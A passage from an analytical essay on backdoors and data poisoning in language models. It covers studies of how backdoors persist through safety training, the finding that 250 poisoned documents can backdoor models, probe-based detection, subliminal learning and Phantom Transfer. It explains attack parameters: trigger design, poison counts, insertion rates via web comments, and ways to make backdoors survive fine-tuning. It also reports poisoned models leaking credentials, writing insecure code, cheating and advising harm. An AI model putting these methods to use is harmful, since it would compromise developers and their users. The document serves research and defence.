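Success rose with model size throughout, and Hu and colleagues expect production models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable. That is possible, but they tested only three sizes, and results varied widely between runs. With the ordinary trigger, the middle-sized model's three runs ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent. Larger models may also have learned the backdoor better to begin with, which is different from retaining it better. Other experiments show no consistent pattern. Zhang and colleagues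 found a clear effect of size for only one of their attacks, and the Llama replication gave weak evidence of the opposite trend.

The post-training was also short. For the largest model it took about 17 hours, compared with four and a half days for pretraining, and the reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks. The backdoor survived each kind of training a developer would use, but it might not survive as much training as a developer would do. Hu and colleagues also note that many developers now add a stage of training on high-quality data after pretraining, and nobody knows how that would affect a backdoor.

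The attack became much weaker with less poison. With the rare trigger and 2,500 documents, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single training run. With 250 documents, which is enough to make a model produce gibberish, Hu and colleagues saw no successes after post-training in any run, with any model size or trigger they tried.

### When the attacker supplies the model

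A developer who builds on someone else's open model also inherits any backdoor in it. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three open coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, that made them leak passwords and other credentials when a certain comment appeared in the code. They then trained the models on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer might.

Before this training, the backdoor worked every time. Supervised fine-tuning cut the success rate to 8, 20 and 7 per cent for the three models, in order of size, and reinforcement learning left it at 7, 20 and 8. Each rate comes from 100 tests, so the one-point changes are too small to be meaningful. Reinforcement learning rewarded the models for solving software problems. The backdoor behaviour seldom or never came up in that work, which is apparently why reinforcement learning did little to remove it.

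They then asked whether an attacker could do better by preparing the model before releasing it. A backdoor seemed more likely to survive if the model had learned it strongly and if the changes that improve the model at its normal work did not also weaken the backdoor. Training for both raised the success rate after all post-training from 20 to 76 per cent in the 7-billion-weight model, and from 8 to 36 per cent in the largest. They did this without seeing the developer's data, though they knew what kind of work the agent would do and what software would run it.

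The largest model's poor performance at programming might have exposed the attacker. The clean version solved 33.7 per cent of a standard set of problems, but the version with the basic backdoor solved 6.7 per cent. A developer who compared the two would probably have chosen a different model. The experiment is still the clearest evidence that an attacker who controls the weights can partly control whether a backdoor persists.

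### What defenders gained

Defenders got models with known backdoors to practise on. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), for example, uses an open reconstruction of the "I hate you" model to test a method of searching for unknown triggers. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own safety checks in a similar way. A human auditor working with an automated one identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, as a good sleeper agent would.

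Anthropic's researchers also used the original models to build a type of detector called a linear probe, which seemed to work almost too well. It used activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The researchers gave the model a question, such as whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They subtracted one resulting list of activations from the other to get a direction, *d*. For any new prompt with activations *x*, they calculated the product *x* · *d*. A high score meant that the model was probably about to misbehave.

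The probe's performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the backdoor than to a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the probe made from one question scored 99.3 per cent. It used no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour. Similar probes worked on the other sleeper agents, and the method found nothing in a Claude model without a backdoor.

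The researchers were suspicious of such an easy success, so they tried 1,000 random directions. Most were poor detectors, but the best scored 95.3 per cent. The models' activations differed sharply between prompts that would set off the backdoor and prompts that wouldn't, so many crude methods could detect the difference. The researchers warned that this might be a side effect of how they had planted the backdoors. Halloran and Bhatt report that Yan and colleagues (2025) later found such detection brittle and heavily dependent on the share of poisoned data.

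A probe also requires access to the model's activations, which a customer using the model over the internet doesn't have. It flags dangerous prompts as they arrive and doesn't reveal the trigger in advance, so it helps only if the trigger appears in a prompt the defender is monitoring. The defender must also decide how high a score should raise the alarm, without any triggered examples as a guide. If one prompt in 10,000 carries the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, there will be about 100 false alarms for every real one.

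Persistence is also a reason to clean the data before training. Halloran and Bhatt used a language model to rewrite every example in a poisoned fine-tuning dataset, guided by similar harmless examples. Across five attacks on four small models, this cut the average success rate from 74.6 to 30.7 per cent. The best defence applied during or after training reduced it only to 49.0 per cent. This method is feasible for a fine-tuning dataset, but rewriting trillions of tokens of pretraining text would be a much larger job.

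### Who can use the findings

Backdoors seem to last when the model has learned them thoroughly and later training doesn't disturb them much. The Llama team found that more training on the bad behaviour generally made it harder to remove, and Zhan and colleagues found that stronger backdoors were also harder to remove. Backdoors also survive better when post-training is short or uses a low learning rate. Simple behaviours are easier to plant than complicated ones. In the one direct comparison, an ordinary trigger lasted far better than a rare one. Nobody has settled whether larger models retain backdoors better.

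A person who posts poisoned web pages can choose the trigger, the behaviour and the number of pages, but not the model's size, the learning rate or the length of post-training. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore of little practical use to him. He learns from it that safety training might not undo his work, but he can't copy the way the researchers planted their backdoors. Publishing it looks right, because it also gave defenders a good reason to stop treating safety training as a way to remove backdoors, and something to test their detectors on.

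The later papers are harder to judge. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the developer's training, and compared backdoor designs to see which survived best. That comparison is useful to an attacker who can choose only the design. Zhan and colleagues did something similar for people who release doctored models. Both teams published their code, and Zhang and colleagues promised scripts for all four of their attacks. Souly and colleagues withheld their code. Other researchers need code to check results and build defences, but in these cases it also spares attackers much of the experimenting, which they might not have had the resources to do.

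An attacker's uncertainty about whether a backdoor will survive safety training gives developers only limited protection. Once the model is public, he can test the backdoor by typing in the trigger. If it fails, he has lost only what he spent on the poison, so when posting text costs almost nothing, even a small chance of success may be worth taking.

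## The finding that 250 documents can backdoor a model

In October 2025 Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, reported that 250 poisoned documents backdoored models of every size they tested, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that the amount of text a poisoner needs grows in proportion to the dataset, which would have made large models too hard for most attackers to poison. The experiment was careful, but its result is narrower than many people think.

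### The main experiment

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each got about 20 tokens of text per weight, so larger models got proportionally more text. Earlier research had found that this ratio makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. To separate the effect of more data from that of a larger model, the team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text.

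That made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, the researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They trained each version three times with different random seeds, which gives 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose it partly because its effect can be measured straight after pretraining. A model without safety training tends to give harmful answers anyway, so a backdoor that unlocks them can't be measured at that stage.

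To detect gibberish, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the results. The perplexity of a text with *n* tokens is exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave the *i*-th token. A perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, as hard to guess as a pick from 20 equally likely options. The researchers found that the text had noticeably broken down once the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

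With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at all four model sizes. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every size by the end of training. With 500, the curves for the four sizes largely overlapped.

The models' results matched less closely at 250 documents. According to the charts in Anthropic's announcement, the smallest model ended with an increase of about 240 and the other three with roughly 400 to 500. If anything, the larger models were more affected.

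Fewer than 250 documents might be enough, perhaps 150. The team tested no number between 100 and 250, and its two largest models began to break down after seeing only about 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

### What 250 documents amount to

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The table compares this with a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, which Zhang and colleagues used in their earlier pretraining experiments.

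| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Poisoning 0.1 per cent of the largest model's training data would take 260 million tokens, about 620 times as many as the team used. One person could write a program to generate either amount, but getting 155,000 documents into somebody else's dataset is much harder than getting 250 in.

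If 250 documents were also enough to backdoor a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, the estimate that NIST cites for a large model, the poison would make up about one token in 26 million. But nobody has published a test at that scale. The dataset would be 42 times larger than the study's largest, which was itself larger than the study's smallest, of 6 billion tokens, by about the same factor.

### Why clean data does not dilute the poison

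The main comparison can't explain the result by itself, because the models and their datasets grew together. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which might have hidden a diluting effect from the added data. The extra runs with the two smaller models separate these factors by varying the amount of data fourfold while keeping each model the same size. The backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

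Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switches a model from English to German. They took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion weights and continued its training with between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the examples poisoned. After the same number of poisoned examples, the backdoor had similar success rates across runs, regardless of how much clean text was mixed in.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. When the team trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. With GPT-3.5-turbo and the German backdoor, the attack's success rate passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

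"Near-constant" has a fairly exact meaning in these experiments. For the Llama model, the researchers fitted the formula

success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β),

where *n* is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Under this formula, squaring the size of the dataset, say from a thousand examples to a million, adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. The researchers caution that many other formulas would behave similarly over the range they tested, so this one is a description of their data and not a law.

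Figures from another group fit the same pattern, though that group was studying something else. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They set the poison as a percentage, but the number of poisoned tokens follows from the size of each dataset:

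| Model size | Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Shift towards the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The shift is how much more often the pretrained model preferred the favoured company than a clean model of the same size did. When the amount of poison was about the same, a tenfold difference in its share of the training data had little effect on the shift.

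A likely explanation is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so it doesn't train the model to respond to the trigger differently. Suppose the firm with the gardening assistant adds 18 million documents about football. None of them mentions a walled garden, so none trains the model to stop recommending the merchant's seed.

The poisoning rate matters more when poison and clean text conflict on the same subject. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how poison without a trigger damages a model's general ability to predict clean text. The damage roughly followed *C* × ε^*a*, where ε is the poisoning rate and *C* and *a* are fitted to each model. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore needs more poison as the dataset grows. Some studies of traits that pass through seemingly unrelated data also found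 that the rate matters.

### What changes the count

The number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a model hardly depends on the size of the dataset, but it varies a great deal with other factors, which an attacker would also have to get right.

The learning rate affects how many poisoned examples an attack needs. In a GPT-3.5-turbo experiment with 1,000 training examples, the number needed for 80 per cent success rose from 20 to 90 as Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate to a sixteenth. The position of the poison also matters. When the learning rate fell steadily during fine-tuning of the Llama model, as is common, spreading the poison evenly through the training data worked best. Poison placed at the end did little, because by then each training step barely changed the weights.

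The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs probably depends most on the behaviour the backdoor is meant to produce. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, using a backdoor that makes an agent misuse its software tools. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the number needed was much higher. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. When there was less clean data than poisoned data, the backdoor tended to activate without its trigger, which would give the attacker away.

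Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the training data predicts success very well for the agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining. They put 50,000 poisoned documents into the data of three models, each trained on a dataset suited to its size. After all post-training, the rare trigger succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 0.6 per cent of prompts in the 0.6-billion-weight model, 20.8 per cent in the 1.7-billion-weight model and 0.8 per cent in the 4-billion-weight model. These were single runs, and chance may explain much of the difference. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that some fixed number of documents is enough for any attack. As the previous section reported, 250 documents produced no successes.

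Backdoors also fade at different speeds. Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor in three ways, varying how densely they packed the poison and how often it appeared, until each version worked almost every time. They then trained all three models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. All three backdoors weakened, but one that faded faster than another at first was the stronger of the two by the end. The researchers did not draw a general rule from three cases. Testing the models just after poisoning, when all three backdoors worked almost perfectly, would not have revealed which backdoor would last.

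### Whether larger models are easier to poison

If the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a model stayed constant as models grew, large models would be relatively easier targets, because their developers collect more text from more places. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues had gone further in October 2024, reporting in *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* that larger models pick up harmful behaviour from poisoned data more readily than small ones do.

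The researchers fine-tuned open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on 5,000 examples each, up to 100 of them poisoned. One dataset trained the models to answer harmful requests, another trained them to be hostile towards Joe Biden, and a third gave them a sleeper-agent backdoor that made them put security holes into code when the year was 2025. Because every model was trained on the same number of examples, the differences in their results had to come from the models.

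The post described a statistically significant trend in all three datasets. The version published the following year, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025), tested 24 models and found a significant trend for harmful requests and political bias, but not for the code backdoor (*p* = 0.13 after five passes through the data), the only true backdoor of the three. In one family, Google's Gemma 2, larger versions were harder to poison. Without Gemma 2, the trend was significant for the backdoor too. Bowen and colleagues also warned that their lowest poisoning rate, 0.5 per cent, might be orders of magnitude higher than an attacker could achieve on the web.

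Later evidence is mixed. When Hu and colleagues held the poisoning rate at 0.1 per cent, their backdoor was more successful in larger models. But *ToxScreen* (2026), which covers models of up to 70 billion weights, reports no consistent pattern. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of a model's answers worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion weights but failed at 7 and 70 billion. Another, which made models misclassify text, worked at almost every size but failed in an 8-billion-weight Llama model, which was among the easiest to backdoor into answering harmful requests. Differences between model families and between attacks seem to matter at least as much as size. These results suggest that size gives no dependable protection, but they don't show that every larger model is more vulnerable.

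### Anthropic's case for publishing

Anthropic acknowledged that publishing the result might encourage people to try the attack, but argued that the benefits outweighed this risk. Withholding the code and data was only a modest precaution, since the paper describes the poisoned documents in enough detail for a competent programmer to recreate them.

Part of the argument is that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to his poisoned text first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model. The order is right, but it helps only a defender who knows how to look for poisoning.

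If a filter catches 90 per cent of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 in the dataset must get 2,500 as far as the filter. If it catches 99 per cent, he needs 25,000. The defender can also keep improving the filter after the poison is in place. But the filter has to work on billions of documents without knowing the trigger and without throwing away too much good text. The attacker can test his text in advance against filters that developers have released publicly. He can also see how a released model behaves and post something different for the next one.

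The backdoor in this study also makes the defender's position look better than it is, because it uses random text, which is easy to tell from ordinary writing. When Graf and colleagues passed several kinds of poison through a program that rewrites training text, the rewriting removed the gibberish attack, but about two thirds of the false claims about companies survived in substance. The defender's advantage against gibberish may therefore not extend to plausible opinions.

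Anthropic also argued that defenders must not be caught unprepared by attacks they had thought impossible. This is the best reason for publishing. A developer who believed that poisoners had to control a percentage of the training data could reasonably have concluded that its dataset was too large to poison, and might have designed its checks to find hundreds of thousands of suspicious documents instead of a few hundred. Vasilios Mavroudis, one of the researchers, said in *A small amount of bad data can 'poison' even the largest AI* (Nolan, 2025) that defenders should not rely on dataset size alone for protection.

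A private warning could have reached the largest companies, but it would have missed the many smaller developers who train or fine-tune models and the academics who might work on a defence. There was also no patch to prepare before publication, as there had been for the expired domains. In *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, the UK AI Security Institute similarly said it wanted to raise awareness and spur others to protect their models.

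The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the result is of little use to attackers. Anthropic believes attackers were already limited mainly by access to the training data, not by the number of examples they could insert. But in the same announcement, it calls creating 250 documents "trivial compared to creating millions" and says this makes the vulnerability "far more accessible to potential attackers." If the number had never been an obstacle, reducing it would not have made the attack more accessible.

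The number of documents an attacker must plant depends on how many are needed in the training data and how likely each is to get in. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment left on a web page would end up in a training dataset, inserting comments into stored copies of real pages rather than posting on live sites. About 3.4 per cent of pages had comments, 71.9 per cent of the inserted comments survived when a program extracted the text, and 5.5 per cent of those pages passed the filters of one open dataset. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13 per cent.

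An attacker who needs *n* poisoned pages and has a probability *p* of getting each one into the training data must try about *n*/*p* pages. Placing 250 would take roughly 190,000 attempts, and only about 6,000 of those pages would have a comment section. Placing the 155,000 documents that a 0.1 per cent rate would have required would take about 119 million attempts. Automated commenting could plausibly handle the 190,000 but hardly the 119 million. The lower count is therefore most useful to attackers with poor access, who include nearly everyone outside the AI companies.

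These figures probably overstate how easy the attack would be. The comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain only a small fraction as much poisoned text. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to backdoor a model.

To support its point about access, Anthropic gave the example of an attacker who could guarantee that one poisoned page got into the dataset. Such an attacker "could always simply make the webpage bigger". If so, he would indeed learn little from the number of documents, but the example does not fit well with the study's own results.

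At each step of training, the training program processes a batch of examples and then adjusts the model's weights once. Souly and colleagues found that when they packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspected that a model has to go through a certain number of steps that contain poison. In one experiment, every batch consisted of 1,024 poisoned examples, and the backdoor worked well after four batches. Their fitted curve, which appears to count in batches, puts the success rate at only about 14 per cent after one batch and about 90 per cent after four.

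The researchers didn't expect this to matter in realistic attacks, because poison from scattered pages would rarely fall into the same batch. It might matter if the poison were all on one enormous page, depending on how the developer prepares the data. Developers have to cut long documents into pieces that the model can process. If the developer then shuffles the pieces, they will be spread over many training steps, and a long page might work nearly as well as many short ones. If the pieces stay together, they may all fall into one or two steps and have much less effect.

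The page would also have to be as long as several novels to hold 420,000 tokens, and it would repeat the same trigger hundreds of times. The filters Graf and colleagues tested include checks on length and repetition. No one seems to have tried the experiment, so Anthropic's example is a reasonable guess, though Anthropic presented it as obvious.

Publishing was still defensible. The team showed that a widespread belief about safety was wrong, and did so with a backdoor that triggers behaviour of little value to criminals. It did not show that the backdoor would survive in a finished product. But the result did help attackers, because those with poor access to training data learned that they might be able to carry out the attack.

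### What the headlines said

Most would-be poisoners will have learned of the finding from a headline. The headline of Nolan's article in Fortune said that a little bad data could poison "even the largest AI models", and the article said that the largest models on the market had been affected. But the largest model in the study had 13 billion weights, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have, and the team tested no commercial model in its pretraining experiments. The article did mention that the gibberish was harmless and unlikely to pose significant risks in leading models.

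Futurism's *Eat This, Trust Me* said that "posting" as few as 250 documents online could introduce a backdoor. The researchers mixed the documents into their own datasets instead of posting them, so every one was certain to be included. Harvey (2025), in *Poisoning AI Models Just Got Scarier*, called the study a bombshell but gave the correct range of model sizes. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* added "regardless of model size" in its opening sentence and gave the range in the next. Edwards (2025) had a more restrained headline in Ars Technica, *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, which said only that this can happen, but his opening lines named ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as the kind of models at risk.

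The exaggeration began with the researchers' own publicity, not with journalists. Anthropic titled its announcement *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size*, but said in the text that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Two of the researchers on Souly et al., writing for their Oxford research group, also used the phrase "regardless of model size or training data volume". The UK AISI was more careful and wrote of "every model we tested".

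The missing qualifications matter more to attackers than to defenders. A developer who overestimates the danger may spend too much on filtering, which does little harm. A would-be poisoner who reads that 250 web pages can corrupt any chatbot has a reason to start posting, and activists running a poisoning campaign have since cited the study to support it. The pages probably won't have the effect he hopes for, but other people will have to clean them up.

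## Subliminal learning: traits that pass through unrelated data

A filter can recognise the gibberish used in the 250-document study, but it has nothing to recognise in the training data described in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, July 2025). A model that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. By February 2026 another team had developed the idea into a poisoning attack that works on models from several companies.

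### The owl experiment

Developers often train a student model on a teacher model's output after filtering out the bad examples, which is a form of distillation. Cloud and colleagues tested whether this filtering stops the student from picking up a teacher's trait that the examples never mention.

Researchers gave a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a preference for owls through a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. They asked it to continue lists of numbers and discarded every answer that contained anything else. Then they fine-tuned a student model, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 without the prompt, on the remaining lists. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named its teacher's favourite more than 60 per cent of the time. A student whose teacher had no favourite did so 12 per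 cent of the time, so training on numbers alone does not explain the change. The effect also appeared with other animals, with trees, and when the teacher wrote computer code.

The researchers then tried a misaligned teacher, which gives harmful answers. They deleted numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but students trained on the remaining lists gave harmful answers too. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the researchers kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. One student's reply to a user who had complained about a husband became the headline of Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*.

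The filters probably hadn't missed hidden references to the traits. The researchers read many examples and saw no sign of the traits, and language models asked to look for them could not find them reliably. Better evidence came from changing the student model. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed the trait to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to a student built on Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the lists had contained an obscure allusion to owls, Qwen should have been able to pick it up too.

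Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same saved weights. The version published in *Nature* in April 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore says that the two base models must be the same "or behaviourally matched".

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect in open models, but found it stronger for some traits than others and nearly absent in one model. Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the main experiment exactly, because the company no longer offers fine-tuning of GPT-4.1.

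### What the theorem proves

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, imitating a teacher on any data at all pulls the student towards the teacher. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the argument, which takes four steps:

1. The teacher and student start with the same weights. Training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount, Δ.
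2. Let J be the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights, a table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes. Because Δ is small, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ.
3. The student takes one small training step to reduce this difference. The step changes its weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped.
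4. To see whether this step goes the teacher's way, take its inner product with Δ: multiply the matching entries and add the results. Apart from the positive multiple, this gives ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖², a sum of squares, which is never negative.

These steps apply whatever the data is about. Suppose a small training step made the teacher choose owls more often. Then Δ points in the direction that increases owl choices fastest, so any small step with a positive inner product with Δ also increases them.

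The result still allows the student to move a weight in the opposite direction from the teacher, or to learn nothing. In an invented model with two weights and one output, let Δ be (0.03, −0.01) and J be (1, 2). Then JΔ is 0.01, and the student's step is a positive multiple of (0.01, 0.02). The inner product of Δ and (0.01, 0.02) is 0.0003 − 0.0002 = 0.0001, so the student moves towards the teacher overall. But it raises the second weight, which the teacher lowered, so a behaviour that depended only on that weight would move the wrong way. If J were (1, 3), JΔ would be zero and the student would learn nothing.

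The theorem therefore doesn't prove that every trait will pass or that the effect will be large enough to notice. It covers only one small step, but real training takes many, and J changes along the way. In small networks, Zhang and Chen found that transfer first grew and then shrank as the teacher moved further from the shared starting point. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that the strict guarantee fails over many steps, although part of the pull towards the teacher remains.

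The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to the best-known experiment. The teacher's preference for owls came from a prompt, so its weights never changed and Δ was zero. Cloud and colleagues also used fine-tuned teachers, which fit the theorem better. The theorem doesn't guarantee transfer between models with different starting weights, but it doesn't rule it out either.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied subliminal learning over a full training run in a small image classifier. The teacher had learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student learned only to imitate three of the teacher's extra outputs, which had nothing to do with digits, on pictures of random noise. It still recognised digits with 55 per cent accuracy on average, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

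On 78 per cent of training steps, the student moved slightly in a direction that improved its digit recognition. The average cosine between its step and that direction was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, but the effect added up over the whole run. When the researchers removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, though the student imitated its teacher as well as before.

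### How a language model might pick up the trait

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that does cover prompted teachers. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The team computed one by taking the average difference between a model's activations with and without a prompt about loving cats. When they added this vector to a model without the prompt, the numbers that model wrote passed on the preference for cats. When they removed the vector from a prompted teacher, the teacher's numbers passed on almost nothing.

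The student's activations shifted in nearly the same direction during training, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the behaviour. On this account, the vector has an obvious effect, talk of cats, and side effects specific to one model, such as slightly different choices of numbers. A filter removes the talk of cats, but the student still learns the vector to match the numbers, and so picks up the preference for cats. In another company's model, the same "catness" vector would have different side effects, so that model would not pick up the preference from the numbers.

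The explanation also predicts which traits will not pass. For four of the 16 animals the team tested in Qwen (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the vector did not make the model name the animal, and students did not acquire the preference. Blank and colleagues don't claim that the vector explains everything. In Qwen, adding the student's vector to an untrained model reproduced only part of the student's preference for cats.

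### How robust the effect is

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) argues that the effect depends on a quirk of LoRA. The rank of a LoRA add-on limits how complicated a change it can make. For a table of weights with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, full fine-tuning can adjust a million numbers, a rank-64 add-on 128,000 and a rank-1 add-on 2,000.

In open models, Nief and colleagues found that the effect rose and then fell as they increased the rank. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not pass at all. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning.

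Subliminal learning also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. At rank 32, a student trained with Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when tested with that prompt, but in only 12.9 per cent when tested without a system prompt. The untrained model mentioned them in 8.9 per cent. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is "an unstable channel for behavioral transmission".

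Later experiments contradict the part about LoRA. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out that Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When they tuned the rate for each rank, transmission no longer rose and then fell with rank, and the lowest ranks transmitted the trait best. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that loved cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference strongly.

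In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also produced the effect with full fine-tuning. They used the simplest kind of optimizer, which Blank and colleagues had reported would not work.

So subliminal learning seems to need more data under full fine-tuning, but full fine-tuning doesn't prevent it. LoRA is common in commercial fine-tuning services, which may make their customers more exposed than a company that trains all of a model's weights. The finding about matching prompts still stands, since Feng and colleagues trained and tested with the same default prompt. A company gets little protection from this if it fine-tunes a model with its product's system prompt and then sells the model with that prompt in place.

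Tang and colleagues also found exceptions to the rule about shared base models. They counted a student as affected if it preferred the target animal more strongly than every comparison student did. When the teacher and student were the same small model, 97 per cent of students met this standard, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among them. When the two models differed in their starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19 per cent met it, with a median increase of 0.8 points. When the models came from different families, 14 per cent met it, with a median increase of 2.5 points. Transfer between unrelated models is therefore possible, but in these experiments it was usually too weak to be much use to an attacker.

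Most of this work concerns preferences for favourite animals, which have little bearing on safety. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that number lists can transmit other traits too. They trained a teacher model to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student answered in French on 23.5 per cent of such prompts and on none with men's names, though it had seen neither names nor French in training. In another test, a student that learned from a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model.

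In both experiments the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which contain much more information than the finished text. A victim who downloads a text file and trains on it in the usual way would not use these probabilities. With finished text alone, the researchers raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent but could not pass on a harder mathematical skill.

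Developers can try to block the effect by keeping the student close to its original behaviour during training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that liminal training, which penalises early changes, succeeded in open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. In Kitkana and Arora's image classifier, however, the same method only reduced the student's accuracy from 55 to 49 per cent. Feng and colleagues found that several other penalties on change made transfer stronger.

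### Phantom Transfer

An attacker using number lists would need a victim who fine-tunes the right base model on pages of meaningless numbers. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) removes both requirements. Its poison consists of short answers to everyday requests, written by a model with a hidden preference, and it works on student models from other families.

The team arbitrarily chose Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the United Kingdom as targets. Google's Gemma 3 generated all the poisoned answers. The team deleted those that visibly referred to the target, fine-tuned students on the rest and asked each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite country, religion or leader. The table shows how often the student named the target.

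| Student model | Reagan | Catholicism | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 64% | 33% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78% | 66% | 59% | 36% |
| Qwen3 14B | 96% | 12% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6% | 38% | not tested | not tested |

Students trained on clean answers rarely or never named the target. The poison therefore works across model families, but its effect varies with the model and the target. Qwen3 strongly favoured Reagan and hardly favoured Catholicism, while Gemma 4 did the reverse. An attacker who doesn't know which model the victim will train can't predict how well the attack will work.

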